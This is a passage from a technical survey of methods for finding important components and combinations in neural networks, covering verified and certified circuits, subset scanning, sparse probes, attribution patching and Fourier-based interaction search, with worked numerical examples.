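The number of extra components depends on the range, ε, which Hadad and colleagues varied between 0.005 and 0.05 on MNIST. At 0.005, 46% of the sampled circuits held, and the verified circuits had 14.5 neurons. At 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the verified circuits had 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons, which makes them poor explanations even though they are proven to work.

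The results also depend on the choice of score. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct class keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits held over the range. These circuits had 5.2 neurons on average, compared with 12.0 for the verified ones.

They also verified circuits against a range of replacement activations. On MNIST, 58% of the circuits found by setting left-out neurons to zero passed this check, as did 56% of those found by setting them to their average. The circuits found using verification all passed and were smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for the zero method and 19.2 for the average method.

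The stronger guarantee gives a smaller circuit, probably because the replacements came from images almost identical to the original, so the left-out neurons stayed close to their real activations. Setting a neuron to zero can change its activation much more. The guarantee covers every replacement in a narrow range, but it doesn't cover patching in activations from a very different image.

### Comparing the searches

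Hadad and colleagues compared the minimality procedures only on the MNIST network, with one image per circuit and 50 images in total. Each circuit had to withstand simultaneous changes to the input and to the activations outside the circuit.

Binary search finished first but returned the largest circuits. The greedy pass took longer and found smaller ones. The blocking-set search was the slowest, and its hitting sets gave a lower bound on circuit size. In some runs, the greedy circuit was as large as the bound, and in some the hitting set itself passed the test. If the test is monotonic, those circuits are as small as possible. Hadad and colleagues show these results in charts but don't state how many of the 50 runs ended in such a proof, so it's hard to say how often the greedy pass found a smallest possible circuit.

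One run returned an empty circuit. Every activation was confined to a narrow range around its real value, and the network passed the test without any components in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues excluded this case, but it suggests that the test can be too easy. A circuit may be provably the smallest that passes and still leave out components that matter, because the test never changed them enough to reveal their effect.

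The search also looked only for blocking sets of up to three neurons. There are 6,579 such sets among 34 neurons, compared with about 17 billion possible circuits. The search can skip any set that contains a blocking set already found, and it can test many sets at once because the tests don't depend on one another. Hadad and colleagues used 14 parallel workers and a limit of 30 seconds per query. With these settings, testing all 6,579 sets would take up to four hours for one image.

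If some blocking sets have four or more members, the hitting set may be too small to pass, and the search then returns only a lower bound. This bound is valid if every listed set is blocking. If the search counted timeouts as failures, it could list sets that aren't blocking, which might make the bound too high.

The limit of three would matter more in a network with many backups. The three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small don't form a blocking set if the test tolerates the small change from ablating them. A blocking set drawn from these heads and their eight backups could have up to eleven members, and there are about 10^16 ways to choose eleven heads from 144. A search limited to three might miss all of these heads and give a bound far below the size of any working circuit.

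### Larger models

Verifiers can routinely handle moderately sized image networks, including some with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues say transformers remain a major challenge. Their MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, while GPT-2 small has about 124 million. They expect their method to extend to larger models as verifiers improve.

A researcher could run these searches on GPT-2 small without a verifier, using an ordinary test on sampled prompts. At 10 milliseconds per test, a greedy pass over the 144 heads would take under two seconds, and testing every set of up to three heads would take about 83 minutes. Any proof of minimality would then cover only the sampled prompts. It would also require the test to be monotonic, which is unlikely for a circuit with negative heads.

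*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that does work on GPT-2 small, but it covers the circuit's stability, not its size. Circuit-finding methods can return a different circuit if a researcher adds or removes a few examples. To find the components that don't depend on such choices, Anani and colleagues randomly delete examples from the dataset, run an existing method on the rest, and repeat this many times. They include a component if the method selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, exclude it if the method rejects it in more than τ of them, and otherwise make no certified decision about it.

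If each example has a probability p of deletion, the decision to include or exclude a component stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. Each run then uses only about a tenth of the examples, and a component that appears in more than 95% of runs would remain after any five changes. Because the runs are a random sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

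This method doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it can use any circuit-finding program that is fast enough to run repeatedly. Anani and colleagues report circuits with up to 80% fewer edges on language tasks, at the same or higher accuracy, so the original circuits contained edges they didn't need. The theorem covers each component's membership in the circuit. It doesn't guarantee that the circuit is faithful or that no smaller one would work as well. For example, a greedy method that always kept v1 to v5 in the XOR network would give a perfectly stable circuit with four unnecessary components.

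## Scores for which exact search is cheap

Some scores have such simple formulas that a search can prove it has found the best combination after scoring a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The hardness results don't rule this out, because they concern problems whose structure helps the search less. Most of these scores need little computation because they ignore some of the ways components interact, so they can miss combinations that a score requiring more computation would find.

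### Adding up single scores

If a combination's score is the sum of its components' values, the best set of k is the k components with the highest values. Any other set leaves out a component that is worth at least as much as one it contains, so swapping the two can't lower the score. A computer can sort 16,384 features in a fraction of a second, although they form 7.3 × 10^11 triples. In the six-component example, sorting gives {a, b}, which would be the best pair without the bonus for choosing e and f together.

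Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, prove that *recall*, the share of images with some feature that a rule catches, is additive for rules from the same decision tree. They train the tree to predict from a layer's activations whether an image has the feature, such as showing the digit 1. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "neuron 31 is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94". An image can follow only one path, so no two rules catch the same image, and the recall of a set of rules is the sum of their individual recalls.

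In one example, 4,000 images have the feature. One rule catches 2,900 of them and another catches the remaining 1,100, so their recalls of 72.5% and 27.5% add up to 100%. *Precision*, the share of the images a rule catches that have the feature, is not additive. The two rules also catch 31 and 221 images without the feature, respectively, so their precision is 98.9% and 83.3% separately and 94.1% together.

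The ten rules with the highest individual recall therefore have the highest combined recall of any ten rules from the tree on the training images. On new images, sets of ten rules had 25.76% higher recall for handwritten digits and 30.81% higher recall for lymphoma tissue than the earlier method, which uses each rule alone. Their precision was less than 1% lower. The proof applies only to rules from one tree. Formica and colleagues train a separate tree for each layer, and rules from different layers can match the same images.

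### Subset scanning

*Subset scanning* searches for the group of neurons whose activations are most unusual for a given input. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues used it in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* (2020) to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They scanned the layers of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input.

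They first recorded each neuron's activations on M = 7,000 normal images. For a new image, they gave each neuron a *p-value*:

p = (number of normal images with an activation at least as high + 1) / (M + 1).

A neuron that is more active than on any normal image gets a p-value of 1/7,001. The score then compares the number of low p-values in a group with the number expected by chance. For a group of N neurons, of which N_α have p-values no higher than a threshold α, it is

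N × [x ln(x/α) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − α))], where x = N_α/N,

and the search uses whichever α gives the highest score. If every neuron in the group is at or below the threshold, this simplifies to N × ln(1/α).

If the highest p-value in a group is 0.05, adding another neuron with a p-value of 0.03 raises the score by ln 20, or about 3, because the threshold stays at 0.05. The best group therefore contains every neuron whose p-value is below the highest one in the group. Adding a neuron with a p-value above the threshold doesn't help, because it lowers the share of low p-values. The only candidates are the groups made up of the k neurons with the lowest p-values, for each k from 1 to n. A layer of n neurons has n such groups, compared with 2^n subsets. Cintas and colleagues take this result from Neill's 2012 work on finding unusual patterns in data.

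For example, six neurons with p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 need only six scorings:

| Neurons in the group | Highest p-value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.6 |

The best group can be very large. If the p-values of a layer's n neurons are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as we would expect for a normal image, the k lowest reach up to about k/n and score k × ln(n/k). This score is highest when k is n/e, or about 37% of the layer. In a layer with 16,384 neurons, the best group for a normal image would therefore have about 6,000 members. Cintas and colleagues' program lets the researcher set a maximum p-value, and a maximum of 0.05 would cut this group to about 800. A researcher who wants exactly k neurons can take the k with the lowest p-values, which form the best group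 of that size.

The scan computes a p-value for each neuron separately before it forms any groups. If two neurons often fire, but almost never together, an image that activates both may give each an ordinary p-value, and the scan will miss the pair. It can also miss unusually inactive neurons. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that this way of counting ties raises p-values. Many neurons' activations can't go below zero, so an activation of zero ties with or falls below every normal activation and gets a p-value of 1, even if the neuron nearly always fires on normal images.

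Cintas and colleagues measured how often an adversarial image scores higher than a clean one, where chance is 0.5. For one common attack on images of clothing, the rate was 0.964 in the autoencoder's first layer and 0.403 in a middle layer. The search found the highest-scoring group for every image in both layers, so it did not cause the low rate in the middle layer. Cintas and colleagues think the autoencoder maps altered images to normal-looking activations in that layer.

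Later work searches for a group of images and a group of neurons at the same time. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) alternates between finding the best images for a fixed group of neurons and the best neurons for a fixed group of images. Each step is exact, but the search can stop before finding the best pair of groups. Suppose image 1 has a p-value of 0.01 at neuron A, images 2 and 3 each have p-values of 0.02 at both neurons B and C, and all other p-values are 0.90. A search that starts with image 1 picks neuron A, then picks image 1 again, and stops with a score of 4.6. Images 2 and 3 with neurons B and C would score 15.6. The method restarts several times from random groups, which makes a good answer more likely but doesn't guarantee the best one. *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*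 (2022) also searches for groups of samples and neurons, and compares the sizes of the groups it finds in normal and "creative" output from generative models.

### Scores that can only fall

A researcher may want to know which features often fire together. Adding a feature to a set cannot make the whole set fire more often, so a set's frequency is an upper bound on the frequency of every larger set that contains it. If a feature fires on 0.5% of inputs, no set containing it can fire on 1%.

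A combination fires only on inputs where all of its features fire, so a search can discard most combinations before counting them. If only 50 of 1,000 features fire on at least 1% of inputs, then only 1,225 of the 499,500 pairs can do so. The search counts those pairs, then considers a triple only if all three of its pairs reached 1%. If 100 pairs did, at most 400 of the 166 million triples need counting. This method is a form of branch and bound. Agrawal and Srikant published a standard version in 1994 for finding products that shoppers buy together.

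The search finds every set above the threshold, which can be too many. If 20 features always fire together on 1% of inputs, all of their subsets, more than a million, pass the threshold.

Frequency is also a poor measure of whether features are related. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all inputs will fire together on about a quarter of them and pass a 1% threshold, while two features that fire only on the same 0.5% of inputs will fail it. Lowering the threshold would include the second pair, but also many more sets. This matters for sparse autoencoders because *PolySAE* found strong weights between some features that rarely occur together.

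Measures that correct for this usually lose the property that makes exact search fast. Suppose neuron x fires on 100 inputs and neuron y fires on 50 of these, so the rule "if x, then y" is right half the time. If x and z fire together on 20 inputs and y fires on all 20, the rule "if x and z, then y" is always right. A search that discarded x for its low accuracy would miss this rule.

### Rules between layers

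Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, search for rules of the form "when these neurons in one layer are active, those in another layer usually are too". They say that methods based on frequency or statistical tests typically return millions of rules, even for small datasets. Their program, ExplaiNN, instead looks for a single set of rules with the lowest score, which is the number of bits needed to write down the rules plus the number needed to write down the activations using them.

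Suppose neuron y fires on 100 of 1,000 inputs. Listing those inputs takes about 464 bits. If neuron x fires on 110 inputs, including all 100 on which y fires, a rule from x to y cuts the list to about 45 bits, because we only need to pick 100 inputs out of 110. If x and y are unrelated, they might share 11 inputs, and the rule would lengthen the list to about 477 bits. Writing down the rule takes extra bits in both cases.

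Adding a rule can therefore improve or worsen the score, so the score isn't monotone. It also isn't *submodular*, which would mean that each rule helps less as the set grows. Without these properties, there is no simple bound for discarding large groups of rule sets, and greedy search has no standard guarantee. Two layers of ten neurons allow about a million rules, and so about 2^1,000,000 sets of rules.

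ExplaiNN therefore searches greedily. For each neuron y in the second layer, it ranks the neurons in the first layer by how often y fires when they do. It then tries the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on as the condition of a rule. Subset scanning builds its candidates the same way, but ExplaiNN's candidates are not guaranteed to include the best condition. ExplaiNN adds the rules that save the most bits and merges similar ones until it finds no further improvement. The search took minutes on small image datasets and up to six hours on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

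When Fischer and colleagues planted up to 500 rules in artificial data, ExplaiNN recovered them with high precision and recall. In a network trained on ImageNet, one rule linked seven dog breeds to five neurons. An image generated to activate all five neurons shows the breeds' characteristic face, while images generated for each neuron alone reveal little. The researchers also cut the connections between each class and the neurons that the rules linked to it. Accuracy on the class fell to zero in most cases, and it fell much further than when they cut the same number of random connections. This is good evidence that the neurons matter to the network, although a shorter description might still exist.

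Formica and colleagues combine heuristic and exact search. Decision-tree programs normally search for rules greedily, but the selection among the finished rules by recall is exact. This finds the best selection from one tree's rules, but a different tree might have contained better ones.

### Sparse probes

A *sparse probe* predicts a property of the input from at most k neurons. Its score is harder to maximise than a sum or a frequency, because the best weight for each neuron depends on which other neurons are in the set. Finding the best set is NP-hard. But if the probe is linear, a method called *cutting planes* can often prove that a set is the best without training a probe on every alternative.

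Let x_i be the neurons' activations on token i, and let y_i be 1 if the token has the property and −1 if it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues use a probe with weights w and a constant b that minimise

Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)) + λ‖w‖²,

where at most k of the weights can be non-zero. The first term penalises tokens on the wrong side of the dividing line or too close to it. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The total is the probe's loss, so lower is better.

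Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, show how to search for the best set. They treat the choice of neurons as a string of zeros and ones and write the lowest possible loss as a function of that string. This function is convex, or bowl-shaped, if we also allow fractions between 0 and 1. A straight line that touches a bowl never rises above it. So once the program has trained a probe on one set, the slope of the loss at that point gives a lower bound on the loss of every other set. The search repeats these steps:

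1. Train a probe on a set of k neurons and calculate its loss and slope.
2. Use the slope to calculate a lower bound for every other set, and keep the highest bound found so far for each.
3. Pick the set with the lowest bound and train a probe on it.
4. Stop when no set has a bound below the best loss found.

The bounds in the second step are simple sums, so a standard solver can find the set with the lowest bound by branch and bound, without listing all the sets.

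In this made-up example, the search looks for the best single neuron out of four:

| Neuron | Lower bound after training on neuron 1 | Lower bound after training on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (exact) | 10 (exact) |
| 2 | 6 | 8 (exact) |
| 3 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |

After two probes, the search has found a loss of 8 and shown that neurons 3 and 4 can't give a lower one. If it had run out of time before calculating the last column's bound for neuron 3, it would have shown only that the best loss was between 7 and 8, an optimality gap of at most 1.

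Bertsimas and colleagues report exact solutions within minutes for datasets with tens of thousands of examples and features. On artificial data, the search identified all the true features and no false ones when there were enough examples. With too few, it was slow and the best set wasn't the true one. Under some assumptions about the data, they prove that the number of examples needed is at most proportional to k × log(p − k), where p is the number of features. For a small k, going from 1,000 features to a million only about doubles this limit.

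### How close the quick methods come

Gurnee and colleagues compared this exact method with several quicker ones on the Pythia models. The simplest ranks neurons by *mean difference*, which is how much higher a neuron's average activation is on tokens with the property than on tokens without it. Another trains a probe on many neurons with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, then keeps the neurons with the largest weights. A third ranks neurons by *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the property. The table gives the average F1 on test data, using the best layer for each model and property.

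| Method | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 5 neurons | 8 neurons | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.26 s |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.29 s |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 s |
| Cutting planes | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 s |

Ranking by mean difference was about 180 times as fast as cutting planes and scored at most 0.012 lower in these columns. Cutting planes, the exact method, add little for a researcher who only needs an accurate probe.

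The table doesn't show how far the quick methods were from the optimum, though. If the cutting-plane results were optimal for F1 over all neurons, no other method could beat them, but the L1 penalty did so at eight neurons. There are several possible reasons:

- The exact method minimises the loss on the training data, which isn't the same as maximising F1 on test data.
- Gurnee and colleagues had to set λ fairly high to make the search finish sooner, which changes the problem it solves.
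- They stopped each search after 60 seconds and say that it often reached this limit, especially for larger k. They don't report the optimality gap for these runs, so we don't know how close the unfinished searches came to a proof.
- They gave the exact method only the 50 neurons with the highest mean difference, compared with 1,024 for the others.

The last restriction also weakens the guarantee when the search does finish. A layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which form about 1.4 billion triples. A proof for 50 neurons covers only 19,600 of those triples. It leaves out any neuron that looks useless alone but helps in a group, like e and f in the six-component example. At a millisecond per probe, exhaustive search would give the same guarantee in about 20 seconds for groups of three neurons out of 50. For groups of eight, it would take about six days, so a faster exact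 method is more useful there.

Fifty neurons can be too many for this method, even though it can handle tens of thousands of features, partly because of the one-minute limit. Neurons in a language model probably also carry overlapping information, since even eight random neurons reach an F1 of 0.755. Many sets then have nearly the same loss, and the bounds take longer to separate them.

*Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) reports substantial speed-ups over other ways of searching for the best subset. It claims "high-quality solutions", which is a weaker claim than proven optimality.

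For larger k, Gurnee and colleagues use *adaptive thresholding*. They train a probe on many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, retrain it on the rest and repeat. The search is greedy, but a single run gives a probe at every size and shows when no small set is enough. On a dataset of true and false statements, accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. An exact search for the best three neurons would have found only a poor probe on this dataset.

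Even a proven optimum can leave out neurons that matter. If two neurons carry the same information, including both doesn't improve the score of a probe limited to a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected neurons and searching again to find the others. They also suggest using quick methods to choose which layers and neurons to search, and exact methods to improve and check the result.

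## Narrowing the candidates with cheap estimates

Gurnee and colleagues ran their exact probe search on only 50 neurons, which they had picked with a quick ranking. In a *two-stage search* like this, the researcher ranks all n components by a quick estimate, keeps the top m and thoroughly searches only those. The ranking step, or *screening*, can make an impractically long search short. The table shows how long it takes to score every triple at 1 millisecond each, depending on how many of 16,384 features the researcher keeps.

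| Features kept | Triples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 161,700 | under 3 minutes |
| 200 | 1,313,400 | 22 minutes |
| 500 | 20,708,500 | 6 hours |
| 1,000 | 166,167,000 | 46 hours |
| 16,384 | about 7.3 × 10^11 | 23 years |

Any proof from the second stage covers only the features that the screen kept, as with Gurnee and colleagues' 50 neurons. In the six-component example, a screen that keeps the four components with the highest single scores drops e and f. The second stage then returns {a, b}, with a proof that no other pair from a, b, c and d scores more than 9. Keeping five components doesn't help either. A beam of width five was enough, but a screen has to keep both e and f, which here means keeping all six components.

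A screen's false negatives matter much more than its false positives, because the second stage wastes only some time on an overrated component but can't recover one that the screen has dropped.

### Estimating every effect at once

Even scoring candidates individually can take too long. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion places to patch in the large language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, because each neuron has a separate activation at every token. At 10 milliseconds per run, patching them one at a time would take more than ten months.

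*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects together. Let z be a component's activation on the clean prompt, z′ its activation on the corrupted prompt and s the score. Patching changes the score by s(z′) − s(z). If the score follows a straight line between the two activations, this change is

(z′ − z) × ∂s/∂z,

where the *gradient* ∂s/∂z is the rate at which the score changes when the clean activation changes slightly. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. Suppose an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.4. Patching should then change the score by about 3 × −0.4 = −1.2. To estimate the effect of ablating the component to zero, we replace z′ with 0, which gives −2 × −0.4 = +0.8.

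Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every component in one backward pass. Estimating the effects of all components therefore takes only two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) similarly estimates the effects of edges, the connections between units, by multiplying the change in one unit's output by the gradient at the next unit's input.

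The linear estimate for a set of components is the sum of their separate estimates, so it ignores interactions between them. It is therefore useful for choosing candidates but not for comparing combinations.

Kramár and colleagues rank components by their estimated effects, then patch them in that order to measure the actual effects. They compared methods by the total number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects, in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative they tried.

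### Flat gradients

The estimate fails when the gradient on the clean prompt poorly predicts the effect of a large change. An attention head, for example, divides its attention among tokens using a function that levels off near 0 and 1. Suppose a token gets a weight of 0.9997 on the clean prompt, and patching lowers the function's input from 8 to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, but the curve is so flat at 8 that the gradient predicts a fall of 0.003, about 260 times too small.

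Kramár and colleagues handle this case by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads and tokens together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a more general remedy, *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG). They blend the numerical representations of the clean and corrupted prompts in five steps, from 20% to 100% clean, and average the gradients at those steps. An edge from unit u to unit v then gets the estimate

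(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × (average gradient at v's input).

If the score is flat at the clean prompt but steep halfway to the corrupted one, the average includes the steep part.

The six-component example shows how much this can matter for combinations. If each component has a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (on) and the bonus is 12 × e × f, the gradient for e is 12 × f. With every dial at 0, this gradient is 0 and e ranks last. If all the dials turn up together, it rises steadily from 0 to 12 and averages 6. Ranked by their averages, e and f are above a, which has a constant gradient of 5, so a screen that kept only two components would keep the right pair. This doesn't always work. With a bonus of 9.5, {e, f} would still be the best pair, but e and f would average 4.75 each and rank below a. Blending two prompts in a real network also won't turn all the components up at the same rate.

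In theory, EAP-IG takes five times as long as EAP. Hanna and colleagues tested both on six tasks in GPT-2 small and compared them with actually patching each edge. They used each set of scores to build circuits of up to 2,000 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges.

- On subject-verb agreement ("the keys on the cabinet *are*"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the behaviour depends on.
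- On naming the country for a capital city, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size.
- On indirect object identification, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while real patching quickly passed 0.8.
- On naming categories ("diamonds, and other *gems*"), EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges when it used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. EAP's circuit was only halfway there, and the circuits from real patching fell short too.

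The last result is possible even though EAP-IG is supposed to approximate real patching, because real patching measures one edge at a time, and even perfect scores for single edges don't determine the best set. Hanna and colleagues also warn that the fully faithful circuit may leave out important heads that make the right answer less likely.

A screen needs to get the top of the ranking right. EAP-IG's highest-ranked edges overlapped more with those from real patching than EAP's did, but only among roughly the first 50. Over all edges, EAP's ranking was closer to the one from real patching.

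### Cancellation and backups

A component can affect the output directly and also through later components. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the estimated total far too small. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

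Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by running the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Their improved method, AtP\*, combines this with the correction for attention. The repeated passes gave higher estimates to some neurons that plain attribution patching had badly underrated. They helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

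Backup components are a harder problem, because a fully dormant backup has no effect in the intact network, so even a perfect estimate of its effect there would be zero. A researcher could use gradients to rank the heads again after an ablation, as Gong and colleagues did with the name-movers, but would have to know beforehand which heads to ablate.

### Screening without patching

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid both interventions and backward passes. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the components' activations on many inputs and tries to predict each activation from those of earlier components. It chooses the weights A to minimise

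‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁,

where X holds the recorded activations. The first term is the prediction error, and the second pushes weak connections to zero. Only connections from earlier to later components are allowed a weight, and each one that remains becomes an edge in the circuit.

Yin and colleagues tested it on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a benchmark built mostly from small transformers whose correct circuits are known. The table gives averages per task. An error is an edge the method wrongly includes or leaves out.

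| Method | Errors | Running time | Share of errors that are missed edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 81% |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 75% |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 72% |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. But the last column shows a drawback for screening, since missed edges are the errors a second stage can't correct.

The method also finds associations, which may not be causes. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to an earlier feature for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two ideas often occur in the same sentences. A linear formula can also miss a real cause. If a neuron computes the XOR of two inputs and all four input combinations are equally common, neither input helps a linear formula predict the output, so both get a weight of zero. A nonlinear version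 lowered the average number of errors to 2.84, but took 3.7 times as long.

### Checking what the screen dropped

Kramár and colleagues also offer a way to limit how large a missed effect could be:

1. Choose a random set of components, including each with probability p, and patch them all in one run.
2. Record the change in the score, and repeat with new random sets.
3. For each component, take the average change in the runs that included it and subtract the average in the runs that didn't.
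4. Find the smallest effect size that a statistical test can rule out for every component the screen dropped.

Each run provides evidence about every component, so this takes far fewer runs than patching the dropped components one by one. In one test, the screen kept 1,024 components but missed a fairly large effect, and the bound came close to that effect reasonably early.

The bound applies to single effects and assumes that effects roughly add up. In the six-component example, including e in a random set raises the score by 12 × p on average, because f is also in the set with probability p. If p is 0.5, the average increase is 6, which is easy to notice. If p is 0.01, the increase is only 0.12, and a researcher could conclude that e is negligible even though {e, f} is the best pair.

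Another option is to patch fixed blocks of components and look inside only the blocks with large effects. This resembles *group testing*, in which a laboratory mixes many blood samples and retests them separately only if the mixture is positive. If only one of 1,024 components matters, dividing them into 32 blocks of 32 finds it in at most 64 tests. Nesting the blocks inside larger ones takes even fewer. Kramár and colleagues tried both versions. Attribution patching was more efficient, but they recommend blocks as an alternative for a single pair of prompts when gradients are unreliable. Patching a block can miss two components with opposite effects, but it can reveal a component and its backup if both are in the same block.

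### Solving for a few large interactions

Random sets can also show which components interact. Ma and colleagues fitted formulas with a term for every pair among 16 features. Listing all possible terms soon becomes impractical as the number of components grows, since even 96 heads have 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the list by assuming that only a few terms are large. They write the score of a set S as

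s(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|,

where the sum runs over all 2^n sets T, and |S ∩ T| is the number of components that S and T share. Each term F(T) keeps its sign if that number is even and flips if it is odd. Any score has an expansion like this, known as its Fourier transform. The six-component example needs only eight of the 64 possible terms:

| Set T | none | a | b | c | d | e | f | {e, f} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
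| F(T) | 10 | −2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 3 |

For S = {e, f}, only the terms for e and f change sign, which gives 10 − 2.5 − 2 − 1.5 − 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12.

SPEX finds the large terms without knowing in advance where they are. Suppose there are seven components, numbered 1 to 7, and the score has two terms, F({6}) = 5 and F({1}) = 2. The search knows neither the numbers nor the values. It measures four starting sets, then measures each again after switching components 1, 2 and 3 (on if they were off, off if they were on):

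| Starting set | Score | Score after switching 1, 2 and 3 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | −3 | −7 | −5 | 2 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | −3 | −7 | −5 | 2 |

The switch flips the term for component 1 but not the term for component 6, so the sum isolates component 6's term and the difference isolates component 1's. The signs then identify each component. The last three starting sets contain the numbers whose binary form has a 1 in the ones, twos and fours place, respectively. The 5 changes sign in the twos and fours rows, so it belongs to component 2 + 4 = 6. The 2 changes sign only in the ones row, so it belongs to component 1. This took eight of the 128 possible measurements.

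This small version works only for terms with one component. A term for the pair {2, 4} would produce the same signs as component 6. SPEX therefore uses more starting sets, which it takes from an error-correcting code of the kind that engineers use to repair garbled messages. It also uses several random switches to separate more terms, and repeats the procedure with three different groupings in case two large terms end up together. For n components, Kang and colleagues' settings need about

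3 × 2^8 × 5 × log₂ n

measurements. That is about 25,500 for 100 components and 38,300 for 1,000. They tested SPEX on words, sentences and image patches, not on components inside a network.

### Interactions between attention heads

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of measurements about tenfold. They noticed that large interactions usually contain smaller ones. In two tasks, when they removed one member at a time from each of the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting sets were also among the strongest. The six-component example has the same structure, with terms for e and f as well as for {e, f}.

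ProxySPEX measures the scores of random sets and fits *gradient-boosted trees* to them. This model adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. A tree that splits on e and then on f can represent their bonus. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into the expansion above and keeps the largest terms, about 200 in Butler and colleagues' examples.

It then uses an exact solver to find the best set under the fitted formula. To handle a product such as e × f, the program adds a new on/off variable y with three conditions: y ≤ e, y ≤ f and e + f ≤ 1 + y. These force y to be 1 exactly when both components are on. For pairs in the six-component example, the solver maximises 5a + 4b + 3c + 2d + 12y with exactly two components on, and returns {e, f}. This answer is provably the best under the formula, but it may not be the best in the network if the formula is wrong.

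Butler and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. They studied three 96-head groups, made up of three layers each from the beginning, middle and end of the model. For each group, they measured 5,000 random sets of heads by setting the group's other heads to zero and counting correct answers to 120 multiple-choice questions on US history. This took about two and a half hours on one graphics card. At the same speed, 25,500 measurements would take about 12 hours.

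They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep, and tested these choices on the other 111 questions. At every size they tried, the model answered more questions correctly with ProxySPEX's set than with the set from a formula without interactions or the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. Each question is worth almost a percentage point, so small differences may be due to chance. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the formula in the later layers.

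These results concern large sets. When each head is equally likely to be on or off, more than 99% of random sets contain between 34 and 62 of the 96 heads. A formula fitted to such sets is based on almost no data about what four heads do alone, so a researcher looking for small combinations would have to sample small sets too.

### When interactions are not few or simple

Kang and colleagues say SPEX can fail if the score has no sparse structure, because too many large terms then overlap for the program to separate. ProxySPEX also needs interactions between features to come with effects from smaller subsets of those features. Suppose a score is 12 if exactly one of e and f is present and 0 otherwise. In random sets, adding e raises the score half the time and lowers it half the time, so splitting on e alone doesn't improve a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness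 by testing the trees on artificial scores made only of five-way interactions, where they did badly.

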